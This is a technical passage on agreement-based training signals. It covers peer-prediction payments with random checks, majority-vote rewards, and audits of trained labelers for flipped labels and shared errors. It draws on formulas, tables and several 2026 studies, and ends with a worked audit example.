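Trusted answers can also supply rewards throughout training. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) considered students who save effort by all grading one another's essays on the same easy-to-check feature, such as length.

Gao and colleagues proved that no payment rule based only on reports can guarantee that honesty pays best for everyone in every such situation. Without information about how the reports should be distributed, the rule can't distinguish reports about an essay's quality from reports about a feature that is easy to observe.

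Their remedy is for a teaching assistant to check each report with probability p. The student's reward depends on agreement with the assistant if the report is checked, and is constant otherwise. Careful grading pays once

p ≥ cost of effort / (average reward for careful work when checked − average reward for a shortcut when checked).

This holds whatever other students do, because their reports don't affect the reward. An earlier study by the same researchers found that such a system worked well in a large class over three years.

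#### Why agreement payments require more checks

Gao and colleagues proved that paying for agreement on the unchecked essays increases the number of checks needed. Their result holds under conditions they consider natural, for every rule they examined that works without knowledge of how reports should be distributed.

Suppose half the essays deserve to pass. Careful graders are right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and their effort costs 0.06. The shortcut is a feature that appears in half the essays and is unrelated to quality. The assistant is always right. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, which subtracts chance matches, sets the payments for both checked and unchecked reports.

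On checked essays, a careful grader earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, and a grader using the shortcut earns 0. On unchecked essays, the agreement payments are 0.18 for careful work and 0.5 for a shared shortcut, the same as for the model copies in the discussion of peer prediction.

| Payment for unchecked reports | Goal | Share of reports to check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Careful grading pays whatever others do | 20% |
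| Agreement with other students | Everyone earns more if all grade carefully than if all use the shortcut | 61% |
| Agreement with other students | One student gains by grading carefully while the others use the shortcut | 70% |

Students earn a payment for agreeing with the group, so the checks have to outweigh that payment. Larger rewards for checked reports would reduce all three percentages. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the designer nothing, which is reasonable for points or grades.

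The same calculation applies to a language model whose majority answer to a question is wrong. If gold rewards replace a random share p of the majority-vote rewards, the wrong answer gets an average reward of 1 − p and the correct one gets p, so the correct answer gets more only if p is above one half. If gold rewards cover only 5% of attempts, each would need more than 19 times the weight of a majority-vote reward for the correct answer to come out ahead.

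Giving every unchecked attempt the same reward avoids this problem, but those attempts then don't change the model, because training depends only on differences between rewards. The result is ordinary training on the checked answers, without whatever the model could have learned from agreement.

### Comparing the anchors

| Anchor | Cost or assumption | What it rules out | Wrong agreement it leaves |
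|---|---|---|---|
| A few trusted labels | Labels are correct and typical; more classes or separate topics need more labels | A relabeling of the whole dataset | A different property, a constant answer, shared error |
| Co-training with one label | Each description is sufficient, and the two are independent within each class | A flip, a different property, a constant answer | Shared error and a different property, if the descriptions are not independent |
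| Sources beat chance | Sources have independent errors and are right more often than wrong | A flip, constant answers | Shared error on questions most sources get wrong, or a different property they all follow |
| Meaning from pretraining, with a penalty | The starting model is usually right; the penalty limits improvement | Relabelings and constant answers far from the starting answers | Shared error present at the start, a more salient property |
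| Random checks, constant reward otherwise | A regular supply of trusted answers; no learning from unchecked ones | All four, on the kinds of questions checked | Shared error that the checker also makes |
| Random checks, agreement reward otherwise | Checks are frequent or have a large weight | All four, if the checks outweigh the agreement reward | Any of the four, if they do not |

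## How to test a trained system for relabeling and shared error

The symmetry test shows on paper which relabelings a signal allows, but finding out which labels a particular training run has learned requires testing the finished system. The table lists five tests in a sensible order.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare independent training runs | A flip in one run but not the other | A flip or an error in both runs |
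| Score known answers in every topic | Any kind of wrong label on the questions tested | Errors in the answer key, and kinds of questions that nobody included |
| Reword the questions | Answers that depend on wording or layout | Relabelings and mistaken beliefs that survive rewording |
| Ask about opposite statements | Contradictions that two systems share | Flips, which contain no contradictions |
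| Compare several models | Errors that the other models don't make | Errors that all the models make |

### Compare independent training runs

Suppose two runs each label 90% of true/false statements correctly, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If one run is flipped, it is right only 10% of the time, and agreement falls to

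0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

| Accuracy before any flip | Agreement with the same orientation | Agreement if one run is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 48% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 9.5% |

At 90% accuracy, 50 statements are plenty to tell the two cases apart, but at 60% accuracy, it takes about 2,500 to clearly distinguish 52% agreement from 50%.

The test doesn't show which run is right, and two flipped runs also agree on 82% of statements. Agreement near 50% suggests that the runs follow unrelated properties or that at least one has learned nothing useful.

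Developers should calculate agreement separately for each topic. If one run's labels are flipped on one topic in ten, overall agreement falls only from 82% to about 76%, which is easy to overlook, but agreement on that topic falls to 18%. With more than two labels, a table of how often each label from one run coincides with each label from the other shows which labels have been swapped.

The runs must also differ in whatever decides their orientation, such as a probe's random starting weights or ICM's initial labels. Otherwise both runs may flip their labels for the same reason.

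Choosing the run with the lowest loss is risky. According to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, when CCS does not center the "Yes" and "No" texts separately, a probe that answers "Yes" to everything has a loss of about 0.0001, while probes that track truth have a loss of about 0.01. Several such "Yes" probes would also agree perfectly with each other. The researchers discard any run whose answers hardly vary between statements, a check that requires no gold labels.

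### Score known answers in every topic

A few trusted labels are usually enough to show which of an accurate method's labels corresponds to which true label, but measuring its error rate takes more. A system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 4% chance of correctly answering 30 questions in a row with known answers. Similar assurance that the error rate is below 1% requires about 300 correct answers in a row.

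Known answers also make the agreement between runs more informative. For true/false labels, the share of statements that both runs get wrong is

(1 + agreement − accuracy of run A − accuracy of run B) / 2.

This formula does not assume independent errors. At a given accuracy, more agreement means more shared error. For example, if two runs are each 90% accurate and agree on 82% of statements, they are both wrong on 1% of statements. If they agree on 96%, they are both wrong on 8%.

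The known questions should include common misconceptions and cover every topic where the labels could flip separately. Someone should also check apparent errors by hand, because the question or the answer key may be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the questions that almost every model missed. Some of these referred to a document that the prompt did not include, one concerned a court ruling too recent for the models to know, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

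### Reword the questions

A system's answer should not change when someone rephrases a question, reorders the answer options or changes the layout. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter instead of following the answer. Most of this effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Testers can take the simple precaution of counting an answer as correct only if the model gives it in every rotation.

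In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used a program to draw each chart in eight styles without changing its data, then asked three models that read images the same question about every version. Agreement across the styles predicted correctness with an AUROC about 0.10 higher than agreement among eight answers about one unchanged chart. But in the group of questions with the highest agreement, the models were right only 86% to 92% of the time.

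Rewording can't expose a flip or a firmly held misconception, because both produce stable answers.

Checking that the variations really occurred is also important. In an earlier version of the chart study, a space in a folder name stopped one of the two drawing programs from working, and the other silently drew all the charts. The choice of program turned out to affect the answers more than any other style feature. Without that variation, agreement looked like a worse guide to correctness than the model's word probabilities. After the researchers fixed the fault, agreement was a better guide than word probabilities for two models and about equally good for the third.

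### Ask about opposite statements

Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite statements to find some shared errors without gold labels. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. The proportion of pairs where this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on the proportion of false statements that both models accept.

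In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement, which is inconsistent. In the other four, both reject the true statement, so their answers are as consistent as correct ones. The consistency floor is therefore 6%, while the actual rate of shared error is 10%.

As with any other flip, no amount of unlabeled data can reveal these pairs.

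For experiments on two datasets, the table shows how much of the shared error was revealed by contradictions. The remaining cases are mixed, such as when one model accepts both statements and the other flips the pair.

| Source of the labels | Dataset | Revealed by contradictions | Shared flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Reading comprehension | 74% | 5% |
| Text answers, adjusted to say "true" as often as the probes | Reading comprehension | 33% | 29% |
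| Probes trained on both statements | Reading comprehension | 5% | 73% |
| Text answers | Film reviews | 85% | 1% |
| Text answers, adjusted to say "true" as often as the probes | Film reviews | 45% | 17% |
| Probes trained on both statements | Film reviews | 34% | 26% |

The unadjusted text answers contained many contradictions because the models said "yes" too often. Training the probes on both statements made their answers more consistent, so checking for contradictions revealed fewer of their errors. The same is likely to happen with a system trained on an agreement-based signal, since the training removes contradictions.

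### Compare several models

Comparing models helps only if they make different mistakes. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With error rates of 10% and independent errors, both models accept 1% of false statements. With a correlation of 0.3, they accept 3.7%.

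Gorbett and colleagues measured this for pairs drawn from 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. After the adjustment for saying "yes" too often, both models in a pair accepted an average of 13.3% of the false statements in their text answers. Probes trained on gold labels reduced this to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the text answers. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that both models in a typical pair accepted in their text answers were false.

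Choosing models from different families helped little. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

Similar correlations appear on other tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values were given less weight. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Errors in the answer key could have produced some of this correlation.

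On the questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best model's 0.905.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to shared errors. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones may also have contributed, but a comparison with independent errors supports their explanation. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and if 15 models with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

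At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time, so this figure is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group as a whole knows the answers.

A developer can try to choose models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. It measured how much better a file-compression program shrank two models' responses together than separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Models whose responses had less structure in common also gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth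 fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

### When agreement certifies an answer

Khanbayov and Kurban derive a condition under which high agreement does guarantee that the most common answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability c and its most common wrong answer with probability w. Suppose also that its wrong answers are spread over at least L alternatives, in the sense that no single one accounts for more than 1/L of them:

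w ≤ (1 − c)/L.

If the wrong answer is the most common one, the level of agreement is w. Since 1 − c is at most 1, w can't exceed 1/L. So if agreement is above 1/L, the most common answer is correct.

If L is 3, agreement above one-third is enough to certify the label, and if L is 2, agreement must be above one-half. If the model always makes the same mistake, L is 1 and even unanimous agreement can't certify the label. L is always 1 for a true/false question because it has only one wrong answer, so agreement can never certify its label.

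In the earlier mathematics problem, 11 of 16 attempts are wrong, and seven of those 11 give the answer 15. L is 11/7, or about 1.6, so the threshold is 64%. Only 44% of the attempts give 15, so the rule correctly does not certify it.

The table shows the values that Khanbayov and Kurban measured on chart questions where the most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Median L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
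| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.33 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.33 | 75% |
| InternVL2-8B | 1.50 | 67% |

A median threshold is too low for up to half of these questions. L was exactly 1 on 27% to 31% of them. Measuring L also requires gold labels, and applying the result to new questions assumes that their errors are equally spread out.

Small samples exaggerate agreement too, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. If a model gives four answers with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the most common answer in a sample has an average share of 67% when the sample contains two answers and 54% when it contains eight.

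Developers should measure L again after fine-tuning a model on its own majority answers, because such training concentrates the wrong answers and can make an earlier measurement useless. When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned the larger Qwen model this way, its agreement rose on chart types that were not in the training data, but its accuracy on them fell by 8 to 19 percentage points in five runs.

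*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives an example of misleading agreement, using data from 53 students who sampled models 50 times per question. In 77% of the GPQA results for GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate.

### Error floors

Some errors remain even if a designer accepts only unanimous answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. Liu predicts it from the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability s that a wrong answer is the most common wrong one. For M models, the formula is

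floor = sᴹ × the product of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j) for j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1.

The product is the probability that all M models are wrong, and sᴹ is the probability that they then all give the common wrong answer. With four models, 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, k is 1 and the floor is

s⁴ × 0.2/1 × 1.2/2 × 2.2/3 × 3.2/4 = 0.070 × s⁴.

On true/false questions, s is 1, and all four models are wrong together 7% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen 0.16% of the time. If half the wrong answers were the common one, the floor would fall from 7% to 0.4%.

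Liu tested the formula on four models from different companies. The predictions in the table use a version of the formula that allows for several common wrong answers. MMLU-Pro's questions cover many academic subjects and have up to ten options each.

| Benchmark | Measured floor | Predicted floor | Accuracy of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 3.0% | 76.9% |
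| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 15.5% | 70.2% |

A low floor can be misleading if the models are rarely unanimous. On GPQA, they gave the same answer to only about 26 of 198 questions, and six of those answers were wrong. Liu examined all six and found that two were grading mistakes. On a third question, every model gave the energy per mole, but the answer key expected it per gram.

Adding different models to the vote helps more than resampling one model, because their errors are less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.68 among repeated answers from one model, 0.52 among models from one family and 0.47 across families. Taking the vote requires no gold labels, but predicting its error floor for a new kind of question requires a few hundred.

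### Why studies disagree about shared error

Researchers differ on how much wrong agreement is "mechanical", meaning that independent answers would have produced it anyway. Much of the difference comes from what they count as independent.

Suppose 90% of the wrong answers to a four-option question are B, and the other two wrong options have 5% each. Two independent wrong answers then match 81.5% of the time, so the known preference for B fully explains an observed match rate of 81.5%. The same rate would look like strong evidence of shared error if it were compared with the 33% expected when all wrong options are equally popular.

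Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the second kind of comparison in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They start with a set of one model's answers to one question, where the most common answer is wrong. They use other sets of answers to the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulate independent answers with those probabilities. The table shows how much of the observed agreement the simulations reproduced.

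| Models | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of GPT-4.1 | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Five open models | about 100% | about 100% |

If the simulation treated all wrong options as equally likely, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement for the GPT-4.1 models.

The gap between the two groups of models may come from how researchers collected the answers. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, each student wrote their own prompt, while the open models all received the same one. One student's prompt might push all 50 answers toward one mistake, while another's pushes them toward a different one. A simulation that uses an average preference can't reproduce this variation. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between sets of answers, the simulation produced even more agreement on AIME than the GPT-4.1 models had shown. But the two groups' data were collected differently, so the study can't separate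 the effect of the prompts from that of the models.

Other results make the explanation plausible. Ali detected no pattern across questions when answers were drawn independently from one model, but did find one when the questions shared a random seed or a set of examples in the prompt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found error correlations of up to 0.65 between answers from the same run, but these correlations almost disappeared after allowing for differences between runs.

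Tieman and Markou instead use the wrong answers of the other 36 models as the baseline for judging whether two models share an unusual number of errors. A misconception common to all 38 models would therefore count as chance.

"Mechanical" agreement can be a serious problem. If every model believes that red makes bulls angry, a baseline that includes this belief will explain all their agreement, but an agreement-based signal will still reward the wrong answer. Figures corrected for that baseline help a designer choose models that fail differently, but the designer needs the uncorrected rate of shared error to estimate how many wrong labels a signal will reward.

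### A worked audit

Suppose a company trains a true/false labeler without gold labels. The company has 8,000 statements, divided equally among eight topics and arranged in opposite pairs. It trains the labeler twice from different random starting points and has experts label 40 randomly chosen statements per topic.

| Topic | Runs A and B agree | A correct | B correct | Agreed labels that are wrong |
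|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six topics | 82% | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| History | 18% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Medicine | 94% | 75% | 75% | 23% |

Overall agreement between the runs is 75.5%, which gives little sign of trouble. The figures for each topic show that the runs have opposite orientations on history. Medicine looks like the best topic.

*Scoring known answers.* The experts' labels show that run B is the flipped one on history and that medicine is run A's worst topic. Both runs are 75% accurate on medicine, so if their errors were independent, they would agree on only 62.5% of medical statements. They actually agree on 94%, and by the formula for shared errors, both are wrong on (1 + 0.94 − 0.75 − 0.75)/2 = 22% of the statements. Dividing that by the 94% on which they agree gives the 23% in the last column.

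This estimate is rough. With 30 of 40 correct, the true accuracy on medicine could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, so both runs could be wrong on 11% to 37% of the statements.

When the company rephrases the medical statements, 97% of run A's labels stay the same, so most of its errors do not depend on how a statement is worded.

In the opposite-statements check, both runs accept both statements in 15 of the 500 medical pairs, so the consistency floor is 3%. If the runs are wrong equally often on true and false statements, they both accept the false statement in about 110 pairs, and the check misses about 95 of them.

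*Comparing another model.* A model from a different company labels 85% of the medical statements correctly and agrees with run A on 80%. Both are wrong on (1 + 0.80 − 0.75 − 0.85)/2 = 10% of the statements. Keeping only the labels on which they agree would still leave one in eight wrong.

The company can use run A's labels for history and the six ordinary topics if it can tolerate an error rate of about 10%. Keeping only the labels on which both runs agree would reduce the error rate on the six topics to about 1% but leave 18% of the statements unlabeled. To do the same for history, the company would first have to reverse run B's labels and confirm the reversal against known answers it hasn't used before.

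It should not train another model on the medical labels, even where both runs agree, because errors that follow a pattern across questions can push training in the wrong direction. It should next have experts label a few hundred more medical statements, to measure the error rate more precisely and to find which mistaken beliefs the two runs share.
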